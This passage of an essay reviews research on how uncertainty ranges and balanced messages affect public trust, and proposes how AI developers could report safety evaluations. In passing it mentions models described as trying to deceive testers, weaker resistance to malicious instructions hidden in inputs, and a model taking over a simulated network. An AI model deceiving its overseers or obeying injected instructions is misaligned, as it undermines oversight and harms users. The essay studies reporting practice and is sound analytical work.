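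The fourth experiment used a more divisive subject, migration from the EU, with 1,050 people chosen to match the British population in age, gender and region. Participants who disliked immigration trusted the figure and the civil servants behind it less than others did. But the range and the caveat affected both groups in much the same way, so there was no sign that participants who disliked immigration used the admitted uncertainty as an excuse to reject the figure.

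On 15 October 2019 the BBC randomly showed its readers one of three versions of a news story. The first gave the unemployment rate as 3.9 per cent, the second as "an estimated 3.9%", and the third added a range of 3.7 to 4.1 per cent to the second's wording. Among the 1,531 readers in the final sample, those who saw the range thought the figure less certain than the others did, but they trusted the figure and the statisticians just as much. This suggests that real news stories can include ranges without reducing trust. It is little evidence about verbal caveats, because the only one tested without a range was the word "estimated", which people in the laboratory had barely noticed. The readers were also volunteers, and about three-quarters of them were men.

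Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison early in the Covid-19 pandemic (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). They told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17 per cent of those aged 70 to 80 who caught the virus needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34 per cent lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding the vague caveat lowered it by 0.26. The caveat also lowered trust in the source by 0.12 points, while the range had no significant effect on it. In a second study, of 2,309 people in Britain, the caveat again lowered trust in the number, but neither format changed trust in the source. Trust did not depend on whether the figures were estimates of last week's deaths or predictions of next week's.

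The range scored higher each time, by 0.8 points in the first British experiment, about half a point in the later British study and only a tenth of a point across the 12 countries. Kerr and colleagues also cite a study in which a range around predicted Covid deaths lowered people's trust in scientists generally, and which concluded that honesty about uncertainty erodes public confidence. Trust in scientists generally is broader than trust in the source of one figure, so the results may not conflict. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a review of this research, finds that admitting technical uncertainty mostly has neutral or positive effects on credibility, with some exceptions.

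### Why a range does less damage

A range shows readers how wrong a number might be. The unemployment range extended about 5 per cent either side of the estimate, so even its lower end meant more than 1.4 million people were out of work. Readers who saw the caveat had to guess the size of the error, and some may have imagined a much larger one. Across the four experiments, the caveat raised people's sense of uncertainty twice as much as the range did. Kerr and colleagues connect this with ambiguity aversion, the common preference for a known risk over an unknown one. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that a range may also make the source seem more competent, because someone who can put limits on an error appears to understand it.

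Readers do not seem to pay much attention to how wide a range is. In the second experiment, with 877 participants, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, and participants' sense of how uncertain the figure was did not detectably change. With nothing to compare it to, they may not have known whether a range of 142,000 people was wide. Many readers of METR's 71-hour estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol would probably remember the 71 and notice that it came with a range, but miss that a range reaching 11,400 hours made the estimate close to useless.

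Figures are not always safer than words, either. In the third experiment, 1,200 people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, presented in one of eight formats. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" did not significantly lower trust, but adding "±99,000", which gives the same limits, lowered it by about half a point, as did giving the range without the central estimate. People may dislike having to calculate the limits from a plus-or-minus figure. However, that format did not significantly lower trust in the migration experiment, so the difference may not be reliable.

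The caveat also took up a whole sentence in most of these texts, while the range was in brackets, so readers may have reacted partly to the caveat's prominence. Even so, a developer can report the invented virology score as 75 per cent, with a range of 69 to 81, at little risk to its reputation. Hawk-Eye could probably show the margin of error around its exact-looking ball marks at similarly little risk.

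### Balanced messages and people who were sceptical beforehand

Besides a range, readers may want to know the drawbacks of whatever the writer favours and how good the evidence is. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) tested a package of five rules proposed by Blastland and colleagues. The rules are to inform readers without trying to persuade them, give both benefits and risks in proportion to the evidence, disclose uncertainties, state the quality of the evidence, and correct likely misunderstandings in advance.

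The first study, in April 2021, compared two messages about Covid vaccines among 1,959 unvaccinated British adults under 50. The persuasive message, adapted from the National Health Service website, urged people to get vaccinated and called the vaccines safe and effective. The balanced one presented vaccination as the reader's choice, gave the results of a typical trial and the frequency of side effects, and said that nobody yet knew how long immunity would last. People trusted the two about equally, with average ratings of 5.28 and 5.39 out of 7.

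That average combines readers who reacted differently depending on their views of the vaccines. People with doubts found the balanced message and its producers more trustworthy, and reported feeling less angry and mentally arguing back less. Keen supporters hardly distinguished between the messages, although the most enthusiastic 14 per cent or so trusted the persuasive one slightly more.

In the second study, 1,034 British adults read about a proposed nuclear power station. The persuasive text came from government policy documents. This time the balanced text was trusted more on average, scoring 4.92 against 4.70 for trust in the information and 4.63 against 4.35 for trust in its producers. A rough estimate from the study's published regression is that someone one standard deviation more hostile to nuclear power than average would trust the balanced information 0.46 standard deviations more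 than the persuasive version. Someone equally far on the favourable side would trust the two almost equally. The same calculation for vaccines suggests that sceptics would trust the balanced information 0.18 standard deviations more.

These gains in trust are modest, but they occur among the readers who are hardest to reach. Greater trust did not come with greater agreement. People who read the persuasive text on nuclear power trusted it less but supported a new power station more. Kerr and colleagues did not ask about support beforehand, so the persuasive text may have raised support, or the balanced text may have lowered it. For vaccines, the two groups did not differ in their intention to get vaccinated.

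The balanced texts followed all five rules at once, so the studies cannot show which one produced the effect. Length may also have played a part in the vaccine study, where the balanced message was nearly twice as long as the persuasive one, though the two nuclear texts were of similar length. Both persuasive messages argued in favour of something, so the studies did not test a one-sided warning. The texts also named no source, and in disputes over AI, sceptics often look at the source first.

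### Words that make a system sound human

Critics of AI companies often object to language that describes software as if it were a person, because they think readers will overestimate what it can do. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), tested this on Americans recruited online. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. The researchers prepared two versions for each topic, with the same content but different wording. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them.

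Some of the questions were about safety testing, such as how far it can prevent people from using an AI system for harmful purposes. Among the 718 people who read these articles, the researchers found moderate evidence that the human-sounding wording had no effect on views of safety testing. They found the same for nearly every other subject, including loss of human control and AI's effect on society. The wording could still have an effect that is too small to detect in this sample, or one that builds up over years of reading.

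Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, including a claim that the technology may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterward, they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and were less confident that testing could make AI safe. There was very strong evidence that their views of testing had changed, with a Bayes factor of about 37, meaning that the observed answers were about 37 times as likely if views had changed as if they had not.

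If that result holds up, a company that publishes a frightening test result might reduce the public's confidence in testing. But the evidence is weaker than the Bayes factor suggests. The study compared the same people's answers before and after reading, with no second group, and it used different questions about testing each time, in a fixed order. If the second set tended to draw more pessimistic answers, measured confidence would have fallen whatever people read. The questions were also about how much testing can prevent, and someone may well believe every number in a system card and still think testing prevents very little.

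The study also does not settle how developers should describe misbehaviour. The articles were neutral explainers, and the researchers changed their style while keeping the content. When developers write in a system card that a model "tried to deceive" its testers, they are making a claim about what the model was doing. A critic may reject that claim while accepting the record of what the model wrote. Replacing the phrase with "gave false answers" would change the content as well as the tone.

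### Risk messages about health chatbots

Most chatbots carry a brief notice that AI can make mistakes. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), by Zhou, Tu and colleagues, compared such a notice with fuller warnings in an experiment on 500 Americans. A group of 116 saw only the notice. The other 384 first read a set of cards, each describing a risk of language models with an example of a bad answer to a health question. Some sets presented the risks in general terms and others as specific to health. Half the sets also explained how the models' workings cause the risks. Everyone then looked at the same five sample conversations.

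The cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, or 0.45 standard deviations. Health-specific cards lowered it by 0.26 more than general ones. Explaining the causes may also have lowered it slightly, but that result fell just short of statistical significance.

The cards did not make people more confident in deciding when to rely on a chatbot, although Zhou and colleagues had also predicted that they would. Confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could easily be chance, and the margin of error leaves room for only a tiny improvement. People who did better on a two-question quiz about AI seemed to gain confidence from the cards, while people who dislike analytical thinking seemed to lose it. The researchers ran 15 such tests, which gives about an even chance of at least one false positive, so these patterns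 need to be confirmed in another study.

Participants rated their trust in the chatbots, not in whoever wrote the warnings, so the fall in trust should not be counted as a harm of candour. Without the cards, the people with the least understanding of language models trusted them most, so lower trust may have been warranted. The study can't confirm this because it did not measure whether people's trust came closer to matching the chatbots' reliability. The lack of change in confidence is equally hard to interpret, since people who have just learned that a decision is difficult have good reason not to feel surer about it.

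It also recorded only what people said straight after they had to rate the importance of every risk. Warnings may have less effect outside a laboratory. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues had 45 frequent chatbot users spend two weeks using a tool that flagged doubtful answers. Nearly all said they had become more aware of the risks, but the researchers found no clear change in behaviour.

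### Whether candour costs trust

Readers trust a number a little less when they learn that it is uncertain. As van der Bles and colleagues remark, this is a reasonable response to new information. For example, a reader may have thought the unemployment figure was an exact count. A developer that wants readers to keep overestimating its test's precision is asking for misplaced trust.

Developers have more reason to worry about trust in the source, and giving a range barely reduced it. However, an average effect near zero can hide gains in trust among some people and losses among others. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* points out that admitting uncertainty may make a source seem more honest but less competent, and cites a study in which 66 per cent of participants thought a source more honest for discussing uncertainty. That trade-off might benefit AI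 companies, since their critics attack their honesty far more often than their technical skill, but none of the experiments tested this.

Being open about uncertainty is not a reliable way to gain trust either. It did not raise average trust in the number or its source in any of van der Bles and colleagues' experiments, or in the two Covid studies. The balanced messages did raise trust, mostly among sceptics.

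People's willingness to act doesn't necessarily rise with their trust. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* pooled experiments on 3,761 people. The experiments raised trust in science but did not change intentions to keep a distance, wash hands, wear a mask or get vaccinated. With nuclear power, support for building was higher with the less trusted message. A developer therefore can't assume that a more trusted report will lead the public to accept a decision such as withholding a model.

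A message may be able to recommend something openly without losing trust. In a randomised trial, *Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings*, one group read a post reporting a scientific finding, and another read the same post with added language about what people ought to do. Trust in science averaged 3.72 in both groups, and the added language did not make the scientist seem less credible. By contrast, the persuasive text on nuclear power earned less trust than the balanced one. But it left out drawbacks and uncertainties as well as taking a side, and the omissions may have caused the loss of trust. Kerr and colleagues note that a message could in principle give all the balanced information and still end with a clear recommendation, but they did not test one.

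Some people say that leaving out information makes them more sceptical. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about Covid vaccines. Roughly a third said that the way scientists and politicians communicated had made them more sceptical, and most of these thought that key information was missing, including uncertainties and harms. People are not always good judges of why they changed their minds, and some may have cited missing information because it sounds like a respectable reason. But the complaint fits the experiments, in which doubters responded best to the message that included that information.

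### From official statistics to AI companies

None of these experiments showed people an AI evaluation result or a system card. Hou and colleagues came closest by asking about safety testing, but their participants read no test scores. Applying the findings to safety results therefore relies on analogy, which is stronger for some findings than for others.

Low trust may limit how well these findings apply to AI companies. The BBC's readers rated the official statisticians' trustworthiness at 5.28 out of 7, whereas most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies. There is some evidence that people's initial trust makes little difference to how they react to a range. People who disliked immigration began with less trust in the migration figures but reacted to the range like everyone else. In the 12-country study, people in France and Japan trusted the source less than people elsewhere,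 but the effects of wording varied little between countries. However, participants had no reason to think that the statisticians, unlike AI companies, stood to profit from the results they published.

Readers who suspect an ulterior motive might take an admission of uncertainty as an excuse prepared in advance. *Public perceptions of biospecimen sampling and uncertainty* cites interview-style research suggesting that where trust is low, disclosing uncertainty can look like dodging responsibility. It also cites evidence that people mistrust claims of absolute safety more than admissions of doubt. A distrusted company may therefore gain little by being candid, but could do worse by promising that its model is safe.

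Kerr and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a number from uncertainty about the evidence behind it. A range around the virology score expresses the first kind, but it can't show that the evidence is weaker because no untrained person took part in the test. Critics of AI results mostly raise this second kind of uncertainty, and research on how it affects trust is less consistent. In the studies that the balanced-message paper reviews, labelling evidence as low quality made people trust a claim less, while scientists who disclosed the limits of their own work either gained credibility or saw no change. Good results for ranges are therefore a poor guide to how people will react when a developer admits that its test may not measure the danger.

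The findings on balanced messages apply best to reassurances. A company telling a worried public that its model is safe enough to release is in much the same position as a health service recommending a vaccine, and the experiments suggest that worried readers would find the company more believable if it set out the risks. When a company issues a warning, the sceptics are people who think it is exaggerating. They might find the warning more believable if it included the reasons for thinking the danger is small, but the studies didn't test such a message. Putting a company's name at the top could also change the result, as it did in one of the experiments with doctors but not in the others.

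An experiment could answer much of this at reasonable cost. Researchers could show people one accurate hacking score, with or without a range, and attribute it at random to the developer or to an outside evaluator. They could then ask separately about the number, the source and what should happen next. The study would need about 1,400 people in each of the four groups, or 5,600 in all, to detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations in the range's effect between the two sources. That is roughly half the size of the 12-country Covid study.

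## How to report a safety result to sceptical readers

Developers will publish many more system cards before anyone runs that experiment, so for now a procedure for writing them has to draw on findings about other subjects, practices from medicine and science, and judgement where neither helps.

| When | Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | Publish the question, the threshold and what would count against the claim | Practice in medicine and social science |
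| In the report | Give the error as a range | Experiments with official statistics and Covid figures |
| In the report | Give the reasons on both sides | Experiments with messages on vaccines and nuclear power |
| In the report | State the comparison model, the conditions and the limits | Practice in medicine and machine learning |
| In the report | Disclose who paid and who gains | Practice in medicine; experiments disagree about the effect |
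| In the report | List what the developer withheld, and why | Judgement |
| At release | Publish the outside evaluator's report on the same day | Judgement |
| At release | Keep product promotion out | Judgement |
| Afterwards | Answer the strongest objection | Judgement |
| Afterwards | Log every correction | Practice in scientific publishing |

### Before the test

If the developer of the virology test waits for the model's score of 75 per cent before deciding what score would be dangerous, it can set the danger line at 80 and announce that the model falls below it. If the model had scored 85, the developer could have set the line at 90. A reader who knows this learns nothing from the announcement, because she would have been told the model was below the line whatever it scored.

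Before testing a model, the developer should publish its question, the score that would change its plans, and the finding that would count against its claim. The question might be whether the model can help someone with no laboratory training rescue a failed experiment. If the developer expects to warn of danger, the contrary finding might be a trial in which beginners with the model did no better than beginners with a search engine.

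Medical researchers and social scientists already register their plans like this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological ability, brings the practice to AI. In one of its example answers, a developer registers with an outside body how it will interpret its model's score. A score below 60 per cent, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skill. A higher score would be only minor evidence that the model has the skill, because multiple-choice questions are easier than laboratory work. A developer can change its interpretation later, but it has to say so.

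A developer could also invite sceptics to comment on the danger threshold before the test. NIST similarly invited public comments on its draft practices for benchmark evaluations until 31 March 2026. Critics might ignore the invitation, but anyone who later called the threshold arbitrary would have to explain why they had not objected before the test.

### In the report

The result should come with the number of attempts and a range. Van der Bles and colleagues found that this reduces trust only slightly. Readers also need something to compare the result with. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added the scores of human experts. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within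 the margin of error on the others, which is much more informative than a modest gain over its predecessor. The comparison was imperfect, because the experts took one test in a harder format.

The test conditions include the exact version of the model, the safeguards in force, the model's tools and budget, and the format of the questions. OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59 per cent on a virology test in which they picked one answer. SecureBio later gave both models a harder version, in which they had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. OpenAI had named the format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published the format it recommended, but readers had no warning that an easy format might hide an improvement.

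*Five rules for evidence communication* (Blastland, Freeman and colleagues, 2020) contains the rules behind the balanced messages on vaccines and nuclear power. Under the rule on evidence quality, a developer reporting the virology score must say prominently that no untrained person took part. Under the rule on misinformation, the developer must correct in advance the most likely misreading, that the model can teach anyone to grow a virus. Balance means including the reasons for thinking the danger is small and giving each one space in proportion to the evidence for it.

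A report should disclose conflicts of interest next to the result they affect, since readers often overlook a disclosure near the end. The AEF-1 standard already covers most of what an outside evaluator should disclose. A list of withheld items should give a separate reason for each.

### What STREAM requires

STREAM turns much of this into a checklist. It has 28 criteria in six groups, covering the threat, how testers built and marked the test, how they drew out the model's ability, the scores, the baseline and the interpretation. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting it in full. For example, it earns half a point for giving a confidence interval and a full point if it also states the number of runs.

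The criteria on interpretation are the most demanding. The developer should state what evidence would have overturned its conclusion, how the model might improve over the next few months, and how long staff had to consider the results before release. It should also describe notable disagreements. In the model answer, three of eight team members dissent, and the developer explains what each of them thought.

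McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM standard treats a report as insufficient for independent scrutiny if it falls short on any criterion. Information in another document does not count, so readers don't have to search for it. But STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a useless test. Version 1 also covers only benchmarks, not trials with human participants.

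Reed and colleagues, all of whom had worked on STREAM, used it to grade three reports from spring 2025, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose companies that already disclosed a lot. All three reports failed the same seven criteria, including those on sample questions, full details of how testers drew out the model's ability, and evidence that would overturn the conclusion. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, so each company could improve by copying the others.

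### The Mythos Preview card against the standard

The chemical and biological part of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Mythos Preview reports thresholds well, stating a "benchmark of notable capability" for each test. If a third of its expert reviewers, and at least three of them, had given the highest rating, Anthropic would have taken that as a sign that the model might help create novel weapons. None did. In another trial, 12 biologists wrote a laboratory protocol with the model's help. They averaged 4.3 critical errors, and Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. Both exercises fall outside the scope of STREAM's first version, but they show what STREAM calls for, because the results could have contradicted the company's conclusion.

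Anthropic also explained why it dropped some older tests, including one whose task descriptions and marking had raised concerns. For a new test of designing biological sequences, it reported how many people took part (57), how long they had, and how many attempts each model made (eight).

Anthropic would lose more points for how it reported the older automated tests. It printed no sample question and referred readers to previous cards for descriptions. It gave the experts' average on a virology quiz, 0.221, but not the number of experts or their qualifications. It reported the highest score from several versions of the model and did not give a range or the number of runs in the text.

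These omissions matter most when a score is close to a threshold. On one long virology task, the model scored 0.81, above the threshold of 0.80, while Opus 4.6 had scored 0.79. Without an estimate of error, a reader can't tell whether the two models differ. Reporting the highest score is a sensible precaution when deciding on safeguards, but it is a poor way to measure progress.

Anthropic did not state there whether it had set the thresholds before running the tests. It admitted that, on a very literal reading of its policy, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help" to teams seeking novel weapons. It said it had meant a much larger step and would probably revise the wording. This explanation is reasonable, since almost any useful software helps such a team a little. But to a sceptic it looks as if the company reinterpreted a limit once its model had reached it.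 Anthropic could have avoided this suspicion by registering the precise meaning with an outside body beforehand.

### One finding, rewritten for two readers

Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack simulation in the UK institute's test. The short description "the first model to complete a simulated network attack" is accurate, but it does not tell readers how often the model succeeded or what defences it faced.

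The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the usual formula for a range is unreliable, and statisticians often use the Wilson interval instead:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the formula gives 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11 to 60 per cent. For the newer version, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, it gives 0.572 ± 0.260, or about 31 to 83 per cent.

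A true success rate of 45 per cent lies well within both intervals, so the two versions could be equally good. If they were equally good and had nine successes in 20 attempts between them, the newer one would get six or more of the nine about 18 per cent of the time. Two intervals can overlap even when the rates really differ, so it is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself. By a standard method, that interval runs from 12 percentage points lower for the newer version to 60 points higher. AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real rise from 30 to 60 per cent.

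Security Boulevard's *Beyond Moore's Law* (2026) also notes that the newer version succeeded in the industrial simulation. That success makes a real gain more likely, but a report should present it separately so that the 6 of 10 doesn't look more precise than it is.

For a general reader, the headline could be "AI model takes over weakly defended test network in 3 of 10 tries", followed by:

> The UK's AI Security Institute gave an AI model called Claude Mythos Preview access to a simulated company network and told it to attack. The model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. No AI model had done this before, and the institute estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours. But nobody was defending the network, which lacked security tools that real companies often have, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The test does not show whether the model could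 break into a well-defended company. Ten attempts are too few for a precise success rate, which could be anywhere from about 1 in 10 to 6 in 10. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, but these attempts alone cannot show that it is better.

An expert needs more detail:

> Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network, in 3 of 10 attempts (30 per cent; 95 per cent Wilson interval 11 to 60). It averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and finished none of its 10 attempts (0 to 28 per cent). Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit. AISI directed the model to attack and gave it network access. The simulation had no active defenders or defensive tools, and no penalty for actions that would trigger alerts. A later version of the model finished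 6 of 10 attempts (31 to 83 per cent). The difference is 30 percentage points (95 per cent interval −12 to 60), so these runs alone do not establish an improvement.

The expert would still want the prompts, the harness and the terms on which Anthropic supplied the model. All the April results came from AISI. Putting "weakly defended" in the headline makes news reports more likely to mention the main limitation. AISI was similarly careful in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reporting that two new models had exceeded its earlier trend but that this might not be a new, faster trend.

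### Release and corrections

The argument over Mythos began about a week before AISI published the best outside evidence. A developer and an outside evaluator should agree on a joint publication date before either knows the results. If the outside test is unfinished at release, the developer should say so. Brundage and colleagues would let a developer correct factual errors in an audit report but not influence the conclusions, which is a sensible rule for evaluations too.

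Promotion is harder to separate from safety results, because a model's general ability affects how dangerous it is. Benchmark scores can therefore stay in a system card. But Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview also has an "Impressions" section of outputs that staff found "particularly striking, revealing, amusing, or otherwise interesting". Readers may enjoy it, but a sceptic who thinks the card is an advertisement will probably quote it. The section would do less harm on a separate page.

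After release, the developer should answer the objection that would be most damaging if correct, even if another is more common. For Mythos, the request for a false-alarm rate mattered far more than the comparison with GPT-2. Anthropic published useful figures on false alarms six weeks after the announcement. When replying, the developer should state the objection in terms the critic would accept, concede whatever is correct, and say what evidence would settle the rest.

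The changelog on the Mythos Preview card is a useful model for corrections. On 8 April, a day after publication, Anthropic listed its changes at the front of the card. It had fixed two misspelt model names, clarified the name of an internal index, removed a quotation attributed to Mythos Preview that came from Opus 4.6, and corrected its account of an outside group's findings to match that group's latest report. However, the entry on those findings does not give the old and new wording. A fuller log would include both, along with who found the mistake and whether any conclusion changed. Each record in Evaluation Cards, a community database of test results, includes a way to request a correction, and a developer could offer the same for each result in a system card.

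### Hard cases

Some details are too dangerous to publish. STREAM proposes giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and printing that body's statement in the report. The institute should state what it examined and whether the missing details support the company's conclusion, because readers learn almost nothing from a confirmation that it received the files. It should also judge whether each omission was necessary, since a company that decides alone what is too dangerous to publish can also hide details that are merely embarrassing. Readers must still trust the institute. The developer can also publish a redacted test question, with the procedure removed but the format and difficulty still visible.

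A reassuring result needs evidence that the test could have caught the danger. The developer should say how long testers tried to draw out the ability and whether they removed the safeguards. It should admit when a test has become too easy to reassure anyone. For example, Anthropic explained that Mythos Preview had exceeded the top human thresholds on all of its automated research tasks, so the tasks no longer showed that the model's abilities fell short. The summary should begin with whatever got worse. Besides the result on safety research, Simula found that Anthropic had given little prominence to evidence that Mythos 5 was worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its inputs and at handling self-harm risks. It found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

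When a result favours the company, for example by showing that its model is safer than a rival's, the company should test both models with the same harness and effort, and include the tests on which its own model did worse. Ideally, it should commit to publishing the scores before seeing them, and let an outside evaluator announce them. If it can't do that, it should describe the result as its own comparison and expect readers to discount it.

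When critics reject everything a company says, it can ask them to write down in advance what result would change their minds, and let them choose the evaluator. Better wording will not persuade them. Critics who suspect exaggeration may need a different evaluator from those who suspect concealment. Some critics will refuse to name any result, and the company can do little for them except publish evidence that others can check. But a company that has recently hidden something should not assume that its critics are unreasonable, since it may first need to build a longer record of candour.

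### The objection that this is only better persuasion

A company could treat this whole procedure as a set of sales techniques and write balanced messages simply to win over doubters. Horizons, a Swiss research magazine, describes a school of science communication that favours a good story and catchy graphics, even if the result is not entirely correct. Times Higher Education's *Unvarnished truths bridge divides. But where can you get them?* lists subtler temptations, including choosing "helpful" data and cutting out uncertainty for the sake of clarity.

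The objection is partly right, since a developer can report a range or list drawbacks without having good intentions. But informing and persuading often require different choices. The persuasive text on nuclear power earned more support but less trust, so a company that only wanted agreement would have had reason to choose it. The procedure also commits a developer to publishing thresholds it might fail to meet and outside reports it cannot edit. In *Be clear, be trustworthy*, Freiberger and Thomas (2023) advise writers to be trustworthy rather than expect trust, and these commitments give readers some evidence that the developer is trustworthy.

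To test whether a format informs people, developers could use it to report sound evaluations to some readers and seriously flawed ones to others. A good format would raise belief in the sound results and lower it in the flawed ones. Developers would still choose which dangers to test for, and no format can correct a poor choice.
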